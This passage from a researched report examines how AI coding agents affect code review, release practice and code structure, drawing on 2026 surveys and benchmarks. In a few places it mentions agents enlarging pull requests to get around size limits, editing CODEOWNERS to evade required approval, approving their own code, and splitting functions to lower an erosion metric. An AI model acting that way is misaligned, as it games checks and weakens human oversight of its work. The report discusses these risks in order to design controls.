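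As rules accumulate, some will conflict. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* includes a prompt that required both a separate style file and all output in one file, so no agent could satisfy it. Other rules conflict only in some situations. For example, the shop may require every page to load within a fifth of a second, but the order service may be too slow for that. If the import rule is a gate and the speed requirement is only a line in a document, the agent will probably keep the import rule and deliver a slow page. The import rule then takes priority because it was easier to automate, even if customers care more about speed.

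### Judgements that resist rules

Some judgements depend on the code's purpose, which import statements don't show. Under a rule in Microsoft's instruction file for the editor VS Code, a component must not use another component's storage keys just to change the other component. Sharma's system cannot determine from file names which keys belong to which component, so it uses a model and issues a warning instead of blocking the change.

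Other judgements are choices between sound options. In the Django case, a blanket rule against `distinct()` would be wrong, because some other queries need it. Yu and colleagues therefore record each constraint as a problem with several possible solutions and say when each one applies. An instruction file could do this too, but Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular repositories in which 74% of the instructions for agents gave no reason. An agent that knows only that pages must not query the database cannot judge whether to make an exception for a one-off report for the shop's accountant. If the file adds that the order service checks permissions, the agent at least knows that a report that bypasses the service would need its own permission checks.

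A check can compare code with a specification, but it can't show whether the shop needs that report at all. That depends on what the accountant does with the figures and what else the team could build in the same time. In OpenAI's project, people still decide which work comes first and turn users' feedback into criteria that the agents can meet.

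## What can reviewers catch, and which changes need a person?

Someone has to ask whether the shop needs the accountant's report, and a reviewer is often the first to do so. Suppose the shop's support staff want a way to cancel orders, and an agent adds a button that deletes the order from the database. The button works and the tests pass, but a reviewer who knows the business would object because staff need a record of the order to refund the customer. The reviewer might also know that the order service already has a "cancelled" status, or that the shop doesn't need the button because staff can cancel orders on the payment provider's website. After discussing the change, at least two people know how cancellations work.

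Reviewers report that such judgements now take up more of their attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company, most with heavy review loads, and a survey of 2,590 of their colleagues. Of the respondents to each question, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 56% agreed that they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem.

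AI tools now remove many small faults before a reviewer sees them, which leaves reviewers more time for larger questions. But reviewers have to work out intentions that nobody wrote down. In the survey, 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain a change than they did before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said they met them less often. One interviewee regularly asks authors whether they meant to add a piece of extra code, and they often did not.

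People miss faults too. Another interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed a bug in mail software but caused a regression in how users normally view their mail. The team noticed the regression only after merging the change.

Review also spreads knowledge of the code. One developer had built an agent to review pull requests but hesitated to let it work alone, because reading them was his main way of following the product. But reading a change doesn't guarantee understanding it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Although 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests, which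 continuous integration already does.

### Review as a bottleneck

Agents increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured both with records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The records cover code, tasks and calendars, so the economists could follow work from the first edit to release.

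Firms adopted agents at different times, which allows a "staggered difference-in-differences" comparison. If one firm's weekly pull requests rise from 100 to 130 after it adopts agents, while those of a firm without agents rise from 100 to 110 over the same period, the estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20 pull requests a week. This assumes that both firms would have grown by the same amount without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the assumption is reasonable because steps such as legal and security approval take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. But the estimates will be too high if firms tend to adopt agents just as they start a large project.

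Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November with newer data. Woodruff (2026) summarises the new estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 718 | 655, with 720,542 engineers |
| Latest data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
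| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

The August data had ruled out a rise in finished tasks of more than 12%, and the November estimate is slightly above that. Better agents in the later months or the change in the sample of firms may explain the difference. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

Review seems to explain at least part of the gap. In the November version, the time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms spent 22.7% less labour on coding and 43.4% more on review. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

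Two days before writing about these results, Woodruff argued that most overloaded teams approve AI-generated code without really reading it. He now thinks the typical firm reads it more carefully and sends more of it back. The extra comments fit this view, but the study has no data on outages. Woodruff also notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, since people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years, with output rising by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. These projections are very uncertain, but the difference between them shows why companies will want to shorten review. Woodruff worries that they could do this by approving changes with less scrutiny, which would make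 approval times look just as good.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that large gains in coding led to much smaller gains in released software. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, so if AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms would raise the ratio of AI to human work by only about 2.5%, because neither can easily replace the other. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not.

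*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that tried to double its developers' output. The load per reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review overtook human review, but merge and revert rates held steady. That is mildly reassuring, although the revert rate includes only faults that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change.

### Limits on open pull requests

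Whether reviewers keep up depends on how often each change comes back to them as well as on how many changes arrive. Suppose a team's agents open 24 pull requests a day, each round of review takes 20 minutes, and the reviewers have 10 hours a day between them:

review hours = pull requests × rounds per pull request × minutes per round ÷ 60

| Rounds per pull request | Review needed each day | Pull requests that 10 hours can cover | Daily growth of the queue |
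| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 12.8 hours | 18.75 | 5.25 |
| 1.1 | 8.8 hours | 27.3 | None |

At 1.6 review rounds per pull request, the team falls behind. After ten working days, about 52 pull requests are waiting, and a new one will take nearly three days to get through review. Meanwhile, other changes merge, so some of the waiting code no longer fits and needs another round. At 1.1 rounds, the same reviewers have time to spare, and the break-even point is 1.25 rounds.

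If the slower team allows at most 30 open pull requests, it reaches the limit on the sixth day. After that, an agent can open a pull request only when another one merges or closes, so the agents slow down to the reviewers' pace of about 19 a day. The time to get through review stays at 30 ÷ 18.75 = 1.6 days.

The limit forces the team to choose which 19 changes it wants most each day. It doesn't directly help reviewers finish more work, but agents can use the waiting time to check their changes more thoroughly. If that reduces the average from 1.6 review rounds per pull request to 1.3, reviewers can finish 23 pull requests a day instead of 19.

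An agent could get around the limit by putting more into each pull request, so the team also needs a limit on size. If larger changes made each round take 30 minutes, even the team with 1.1 rounds would need 13.2 hours a day. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% said the pull requests they reviewed were already too large at least half the time.

### What reviewers find useful

The same survey asked developers which measures, other than ways of using AI, had helped them cope. They could pick two as the most helpful.

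| Measure | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, for example with a passing build, before review | 41% | 15% |
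| The system blocks changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

Size limits may rank low mainly because few developers had seen them in use. The survey measured opinion, so it doesn't show how many faults any of these measures prevented or how much time they saved.

The two most popular measures give work back to the author. A reviewer who has to discover the purpose of a change will probably need a round of questions before the real review can start. A short note can save that round:

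```
Purpose: support staff can cancel an order and still refund it.
Decision: keep the order and set its status to "cancelled".
Not included: cancelling part of an order.
Check: cancel a paid order, then issue a refund.
```

The author should at least read this note and correct it if the agent misunderstood the request. For the delete button, the note's first line might have read "support staff can remove unwanted orders", and a reviewer could have objected before looking at any code.

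Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put their code through rounds of AI review before they ask a colleague to review it. This would remove minor faults and might help authors understand what they are submitting. It would also spare the reviewer from checking each of the AI's comments. Some interviewees had found that authors were passing their review comments to an agent and adding nothing. This is the clipboard problem that Costa described, except that the go-between is a colleague.

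### How reliable are AI reviewers?

AI review is already common. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews and that over a fifth of reviews on GitHub involve an agent.

Among the survey respondents who used AI for review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty. Developers with too much to review have the most reason to try these tools, so this result doesn't show that the tools are useless. One interviewee, for example, had built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. A fair test would randomly assign the tool to half of a group of reviewers with similar workloads.

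The most frequent complaint about AI comments was that they missed important issues, which 54% of respondents said happened at least half the time. The figure was 42% for nitpicking and 35% for inaccurate comments.

#### Reviews by the same model

An agent that misread the free-delivery rule may approve its own mistake in review, especially if its earlier reasoning is still in its context window. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote.

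*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much a new session or a different model helps reviewers find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, each with five planted errors. Reviewers then looked for these errors across 900 sessions, using the same model, GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini models.

Using a new session alone made little difference. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), had reported that reviews in new sessions did better than reviews in the original conversation. The later analysis, which left out one unreliable set of records, found no significant difference between them, with F1 scores of 28.6% and 27.1%. An F1 score falls when a reviewer misses errors or raises false alarms.

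Combining models helped more:

| Two reviews of the same work | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- |
| Two new sessions with the model that wrote it | 42.7% |
| One new session with that model and one with GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |

The mixed pair found about 85 of the 150 errors, and the same-model pair found 64. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The smallest Gemini model offered no advantage over the model that wrote the work.

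The models also missed many of the same errors. Two sessions of the same model both found 52.2% of the errors that at least one of them found. For pairs of different models, the overlap was still 37% to 46%. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Using a reviewer from another company reduces shared errors but doesn't remove them.

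This is useful but limited evidence about code review. Only ten of the 30 pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords. The records for the same-model reviews lack the models' original output, so nobody can fully check them.

#### False alarms

AI reviewers also reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had models judge whether correct and faulty solutions met the stated requirements. The models often classified correct solutions as failing to meet them.

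False alarms matter more when most of the code is good. In the earlier example, 97 changes passed every check and 12 of them were faulty. Suppose an AI reviewer flags half of the faulty changes and one in five of the good ones:

- It flags 6 faulty changes and 17 good ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are right.
- It leaves 74 changes without a flag, including 6 faulty ones.

The share of faulty changes among those not flagged falls from 12% to 8%, which is a useful reduction. But if the team used this reviewer as a gate, it would block nearly three good changes for every faulty one, and agents would try to fix code that was already correct. It would be better to use the reviewer as a sensor and let the author decide which comments to act on.

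Asking the same model to review again may make the results worse. In another of Song's earlier studies, a second round of review raised the number of false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. A large number of comments is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is good. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) instead measures whether the program is more correct after review than before, and separately counts the faults the reviewer fixed and those it introduced. For example, a reviewer whose comments led to ten fixes and eight new faults would have a net gain of two.

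### Sorting changes by risk

Organisations disagree about whether every change needs a human reviewer. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from Debian, which produces a version of Linux, and OWASP, which publishes security advice, require human review of all pull requests. OpenAI's Codex team makes it optional. The company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

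The case for human review is partly about responsibility. The essay *the final bottleneck* argues that if machines cannot be accountable, people must be able to understand what the machines produce. In practice, responsibility is often unclear. The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and software merges it. 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it.

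A person's attention is worth most where a mistake would do serious harm, where the team could not undo it, or where automatic checks are weak. The shop might sort its changes like this:

| Change | Harm if it is wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Automatic checks | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout of a help page | Small | Yes, at once | Screenshots | Merges after the checks |
| Minor update to a date library | Moderate | Yes | Thorough tests | Merges after the checks, with a staged release |
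| Delivery fee | Wrong charges | Yes, but it must refund customers | Approved examples | A person approves the rule and the examples |
| Permission to view orders | Exposed private data | No | Few tests for missing permission checks | The owner of that code reads the change |
| Removal of a database column | Lost data | Only from a backup | Weak | The database owner reads the change and the recovery plan |

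Even a one-line change can need a person. The size of a change affects how long it takes to review, but is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. For example, one line can remove a permission check or introduce a wrong comparison into the delivery fee calculation.

In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, authorisation, database structure and interfaces shared with other software should go to an engineer who owns that area, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

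CodeRabbit applies a policy like this to its own engineers. Most of its low-risk changes go out without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must have a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill gave no defect rates, and CodeRabbit profits if other companies rely more on AI review.

Another company chose a rule based on who wrote the code. Woodruff reports that one of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said the company had suffered outages from AI-generated changes and now required senior approval for all such code. This rule is easy to understand, but if agents write nearly all of a company's code, senior engineers will have to approve help pages as well as payment logic, and the important changes will wait in the same queue.

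#### Enforcing the routes

A harness can apply part of such a scheme by looking at which files a change touches. On GitHub, a team can list the owners of each folder in a file named `CODEOWNERS`:

```
/payments/      @billing-team
/permissions/   @security-team
/migrations/    @database-team
/CODEOWNERS     @platform-team
```

If the project's merge rules require approval from owners, a pull request that edits `payments/` can't be merged until the billing team approves it. The last line stops an agent from changing the owners to get around the rule.

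Rules based on folder names can miss indirect effects. Suppose the payment code uses a rounding function from `utils/`. An agent that changes the function alters what customers pay without touching `payments/`. The harness can catch this by tracing which parts of the program import the edited file and applying the strictest rule that covers any of them. This will sometimes send a harmless change to the billing team, but it is safer than letting the agent decide how risky its own work is.

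The team also needs to check the changes that merge automatically. If a person reads a random 60 of them and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be almost 5% at 95% confidence, and higher if the reader missed something. If the sample contains a serious fault, the team can move that kind of change to a stricter route. Records of faults found after release would also help, but only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations kept them.

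### Releasing changes in stages

Some faults will get past both the checks and the reviewers. In a staged release, the team first gives a change to a small share of users and watches for problems before extending it to everyone. If problems appear, the team returns those users to the previous version (a rollback).

Suppose the shop takes 500 orders an hour and needs four hours to notice a fault. A full release would expose 2,000 orders to the fault, and a release to 1% of customers would expose about 20.

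A fault can also go unnoticed in the small stage. If it affects one order in 200, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 20 orders. The shop could keep the stage open longer or extend it to 5% and then 25% of customers before releasing the change to everyone. Each stage should last long enough to include the cases the team is worried about. For example, a few hours in the middle of the month would be a poor test of a change to the monthly invoices.

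Someone also has to decide what to monitor. Most monitoring tracks crashes, slow pages and failed requests. Wrongly charging a customer €5 for delivery on an order of exactly €50 causes none of these. To catch that mistake, the shop would have to monitor the fees it charges, for example by raising an alarm whenever an order of €50 or more includes a delivery charge.

A rollback restores the old program but not everything the new one did. It can't recall an email or make exposed data private again. It also can't restore deleted records, although the team can often rearrange the work so that deletion comes last. To replace a database column safely, the agent can make four separate changes:

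1. Add the new column and keep the old one.
2. Write new data to both columns and copy the existing data across.
3. Read from the new column while continuing to write to both.
4. Stop using the old column, then delete it once the new one has worked for a while.

The team can reverse the first three changes without losing orders, because the old column still has all the data. A person can then concentrate on the final deletion and check that no other program, such as the accountant's report, still reads the old column.

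## Does code structure worsen as an agent keeps extending it?

Code structure usually worsens as an agent keeps extending it, unless the agent gets feedback about structure. Tests and reviewers mostly judge one change at a time, and each change may add only a branch or two to an already long function. In the main study of this problem, complexity became more concentrated in large functions in 77% of runs. In a later trial, agents given a list of their overly complex functions almost eliminated this concentration, though mostly by splitting long functions into shorter ones.

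### Programs that grow in steps

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 36 programs in a total of 196 steps, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each program, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets an extended specification and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier conversation. Benchmarks like SWE-bench start every task from code that people wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own design.

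The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, such as the command a user types and the expected output. The agent decides how to divide the code into files and functions. It never sees the tests. Each checkpoint's tests include all those from earlier checkpoints.

One of the 36 programs is a code-search tool, which grows like this:

1. Search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression (a pattern of characters).
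2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Search by the structure of the code. For example, `$X == $X` finds any comparison of something with itself.
4. Select pieces of code by more detailed rules, and fix them automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

At the first checkpoint, an agent can write Python into the program's logic or keep a table of languages:

```
if path.endswith(".py"):
    search(path, "python")

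language = LANGUAGES.get(extension(path))
if language:
    search(path, language)
```

Both versions pass the first tests, and the first is simpler. But the first version needs new branches for JavaScript and C++ at the second checkpoint and for three more languages at the fifth, possibly in several places. In the version with the table, the agent can add most of the support for these languages as new entries.

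The third checkpoint is harder to meet with a hasty design. Regular expressions can't reliably match nested code, so the tool now needs a parser for each language to work out the structure of a file. The agent can reorganise the program around parsers or add them beside the existing text search. In one solution, the function `find_matches_in_file()` had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint and contained most of the program's decisions. It had a branch for each kind of rule, then checked the kind of rule again further down.

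### Measuring erosion and verbosity

To measure this, Orlanski and colleagues start from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly its number of branches plus one. They combine it with the function's length to get a "complexity mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of source code)

The square root makes length matter less than complexity. If two functions are equally complex and one is four times as long, it has only twice the mass. Structural erosion is then the share of the program's mass in functions with complexity above 10:

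erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a small search tool has four functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search the files | 24 | 100 | 24 × 10 = 240 |
| Load the rules | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Print a match | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Report an error | 6 | 9 | 6 × 3 = 18 |

The total mass is 300, and only the first function is above the threshold, so erosion is 240 ÷ 300 = 0.80.

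Now the agent splits the first function into four functions of 25 lines each, with complexities of 7, 7, 7 and 6. None is above 10, so erosion falls to 0. But the program makes the same decisions as before. The old function had 23 branches, and the new ones have 6 + 6 + 6 + 5 = 23.

The split may still be an improvement. If each new function does one job, such as choosing the files or applying the text rules, a programmer can read and test it on its own. If the agent just cuts the code every 25 lines and passes a dozen variables from each piece to the next, the result is probably harder to follow than before. Erosion is 0 in both cases. In *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post about trying to measure sloppy code at the company Earendil, Sebastian (2026) argues that such judgements often require human intuition and taste.

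The threshold also means a small edit can change the score sharply in a small program. Four 25-line functions with a complexity of 10 each give an erosion of 0. Adding one `if` to one of them raises erosion to 55 ÷ 205 = 0.27. Because erosion is a share, it can also change when the complex code doesn't. Deleting the three small functions from the search tool would raise its erosion from 0.80 to 1.

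Verbosity is the share of lines that match a rule for wasteful code or duplicate the structure of other lines. One rule flags `a < b and b < c`, because Python allows the shorter `a < b < c`. If a 200-line program has 60 flagged lines and 40 duplicated ones, and 20 lines are both, its verbosity is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40.

Duplication can be a deliberate choice, though. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the average for agents, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

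### What happened to the programs

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The basic prompt told the agents to solve the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that increase is because bigger programs have more functions, but the average complexity of the most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

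The clearest example is the `main()` function that Opus 4.7 wrote for Forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. At the first checkpoint, the function had 38 lines, a complexity of 13 and a mass of about 80, and it used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines, a complexity of 92 and a mass of about 1,425. The agent had dropped the library and written two branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`, without writing a shared helper.

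No agent completed any of the 36 programs without failing a test. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This is a harsh measure, because a mistake at the second checkpoint can cause failures at all the later ones. If we count only the tests that were new at each checkpoint, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

The benchmark *FeatureArc* (2026) tested ten agents as they extended their own features over two to ten stages. They succeeded at the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked as a whole. In the stages after a failure, the agents did not notice the earlier error about 95% of the time. These are failures of correctness rather than structure, and an agent can carry a bug forward in tidy code. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with test performance at the next checkpoint.

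### Do human projects decline in the same way?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each one's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |
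| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The 53% covers 196 of the repositories and is close to the 50% we would expect if erosion were equally likely to rise or fall. By contrast, verbosity rose almost as often in human projects as in agents' programs, though by much less.

The growth rates are the weakest part of the comparison because a step means different things for agents and repositories. An agent's step is one checkpoint, which may add a whole new feature to a program that is still small. A repository's step is the time between two sampled commits, which could be a day or a year, in a codebase of up to two million lines.

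The size of the codebase alone can account for a big difference in how much erosion rises. In the small search tool, adding the 100-line function raised erosion from 0 to 0.80. Adding the same function to a project with a total mass of 30,000, of which 10,000 is above the threshold, would raise erosion from 0.333 to 0.339, which is about the typical human step.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models on updating existing Python projects to their next release. The projects started with an average erosion of 0.33, similar to the human repositories. When the agents received only general advice about code quality, erosion changed by between −0.0001 and +0.0009 per update, far less than SlopCodeBench's 0.0264 per checkpoint and also less than the human figure. This suggests that the fivefold difference in growth is due more to the programs being small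 than to who wrote them. It doesn't show that agents maintain old code better than people do, because there were only six projects and the agents often left much of the update undone.

The difference in average levels is harder to explain away. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had an erosion of 0.33, so the low human figure does not come only from famous projects with many reviewers. Agent-written code in the human repositories probably didn't distort the figures much either, since 9,705 of the 13,667 sampled commits predate ChatGPT.

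Still, the agents' programs differ from the human projects. Orlanski and colleagues chose problems in which poor design would cause trouble, and many of them involve reading options and choosing between commands, which requires many branches. The agents had also been told that only solving the specification mattered, while many of the human projects presumably had some form of review. The study did not include a fair test, in which people would extend the same 36 programs under the same instructions.

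### Better prompts and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to produce better code. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told agents to group related functions and avoid "god functions", needless checks, heavy nesting and long chains of `if` and `else`. In the "plan-first" prompt, they told agents to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then refactor it. In both, they also discouraged agents from writing many helper functions, a restriction that makes long functions harder to break up.

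| | Basic prompt | Anti-slop | Plan-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Average erosion** | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| **Checkpoints that passed every test** | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

The prompts made the code much less eroded from the start, and less verbose. But they raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average, and in five of the six comparisons fewer checkpoints passed every test. For GPT-5.5, the number fell from 29 of 196 to 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with plan-first. The other drops were two to six checkpoints, which could easily be chance. The share of checkpoints that passed the core feature tests hardly changed with plan-first and fell by one to four percentage points with anti-slop.

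In most cases the code started out better but still got worse as the agent extended it. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, which produced better code at the end than at the beginning. One combination of model and prompt is weak evidence, but it shows that decline is not inevitable.

Newer models have not solved the problem by themselves. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists results from late 2026:

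| Model | Erosion at medium effort | Erosion at very high effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.700 | 0.495 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.701 | 0.559 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.789 | 0.754 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.467 at very high effort, only slightly better than the older GPT-5.5's 0.494 (lower is better). More computation seems to help more than a newer model does. But for Opus 5.5, the extra computation raised the cost per checkpoint from $0.99 to $4.17, and slightly fewer checkpoints passed every test.

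These are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the newer models' code gets worse from one checkpoint to the next. The leaderboard also doesn't label the prompts. Its lowest erosion, 0.280 for GPT-5.4, comes from the anti-slop run, so it is weak evidence of how that model behaves by default. The verbosity column is harder to use, because most programs have a verbosity score lower than their share of flagged lines, even though the score is supposed to include those lines.

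In all of these runs, the agents saw neither the tests nor the quality scores. An agent can follow a general instruction in its prompt, such as to avoid long functions, but it can't learn from the prompt that `main()` has just reached a complexity of 40. SlopCodeBench therefore shows how code changes when agents get no automated feedback on its structure. It doesn't test whether such feedback would stop the decline.

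### Telling the agent which functions are too complex

Chapados and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 35 of SlopCodeBench's problems. After each turn in which the agent changed code, their tool measured the functions it had touched and added any with a complexity above 6 to the agent's context. An entry looks roughly like this:

```
src/search.py:60 find_matches
complexity 18 (limit 6); new this turn
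```

The list came with general advice, such as simplifying nested code and moving separate tasks into clearly named functions. Advice after every change might have an effect of its own, so a second group of agents received the advice without any measurements. A third group received no messages.

| Model | Change in erosion from advice alone | Erosion with advice alone | Further change from the complexity list |
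| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.202 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −0.180 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.383 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.133 | 0.696 | −0.692 |

With the list, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. The advice alone was nearly enough for Haiku, but Luna's code remained badly eroded until Luna received the measurements. The list was a sensor rather than a gate, so the agents were free to ignore it, but they went back to between 87% and 94% of the listed functions.

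The drop in erosion overstates how much the code improved, because an agent that keeps every function at 6 or below automatically has an erosion of 0. It can do that by splitting functions without simplifying anything, as in the search tool. Chapados and colleagues checked for this by remeasuring the programs with each function that had only one caller counted as part of that caller. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the drop remained.

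That check also undoes the good splits, so it probably understates the benefit. Two other findings suggest that the agents did more than cut code into pieces. For the same three models, the total number of branches fell by 14% to 21%, which splitting alone can't achieve. When the researchers read 20 of the largest reductions by DeepSeek and GLM, they judged that 17 had divided the code into named parts that a programmer could test separately. So the agents mostly reorganised the code, apparently in a useful way, and moderately simplified its logic.

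#### Effects on correctness

The complexity list had no detectable effect on hidden test results, with an average difference of +0.3 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to +1.8). This is more encouraging than the results of the prompt experiment and of Kadam's loop, in which analyser feedback reduced the number of tasks Opus 5.5 solved.

Chapados and colleagues also tried a second list, of changed lines that the agent's own tests did not run. With both lists, the share of hidden tests that passed fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The interval just includes zero, but two other analyses suggest a small loss, so the combination may do some harm.

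Used alone, the list of untested lines raised erosion by 0.057 on average. The researchers don't explain why, but a team can't expect a sensor for one quality to protect another. Producing the list was also slow on these problems, because the tool had to rerun the agent's tests after each measured change. The reruns added 33% to 44% to the time the model took. Measuring complexity only requires reading the changed files.

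#### How far the result goes

The trial used only Python and one harness, and its programs grew over at most eight checkpoints. No group of agents was told the limit of 6 without also receiving measurements, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having a clear target and how much from seeing which functions missed it.

Feedback made little difference to large existing projects. In the release updates, the list lowered erosion by about 0.004 on average, from a starting level of 0.33. This makes sense, since the list covered only functions the agent had just changed. To improve older code, a team also needs something that checks the rest of the codebase, such as the scheduled clean-up tasks OpenAI uses.

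## Does agent-written code make later work harder?

Agents solve fewer tasks when they start from agent-written code than from human-written code. Two studies from 2026 each imply an average loss of about 5.5 percentage points. Their results differ on whether any loss remains once the agent's code passes all the earlier tests. There is less evidence about people. One trial found no clear difference in how long developers took to extend AI-assisted code, while another found that students understood their programs less well when an agent had written them.

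Measures such as structural erosion describe the code, but not how much extra work the next person or agent must do to change it. That extra work is called technical debt, and the most direct way to measure it is to have someone attempt the next change.

### The same task from two starting points

Suppose an agent solves 60 of the first 100 tasks in a project and 45 of the next 100. The code it wrote earlier may have made the later tasks harder, or those tasks may have been harder to begin with. Researchers can separate these explanations with a paired design. They give the same agent the same later task twice, with the same tests, starting once from code that the project's developers wrote and once from code that an agent wrote.

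difference = (tasks solved only from agent code − tasks solved only from human code) ÷ all tasks

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks twice, starting once from agent-written code and once from human-written code. If it solves 7 tasks only from the agent-written code and 12 only from the human-written code, its success rate is 5 percentage points lower with agent-written code. Tasks with the same outcome in both runs don't affect this difference. An agent's results vary from run to run, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence, but the chance differences should mostly cancel out over hundreds of pairs.

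Agent code can make later work harder in two ways. First, the code may work but be hard to change, like the web shop's ten pages that each run their own database queries. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this code debt.

Now suppose the agent writes the rule only once but wrongly charges €5 on an order of exactly €50. If the next task is to offer express delivery for €4 more than the standard fee, an agent that reuses the function will get the express price wrong too. Better-organised code would reduce code debt, but preventing this kind of inherited failure would take a test of the €50 case.

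### When the agent's code passes its tests

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, looked for a loss in agent code that had already passed its tests. Their method, CodeThread, turns a task from an existing benchmark into two steps:

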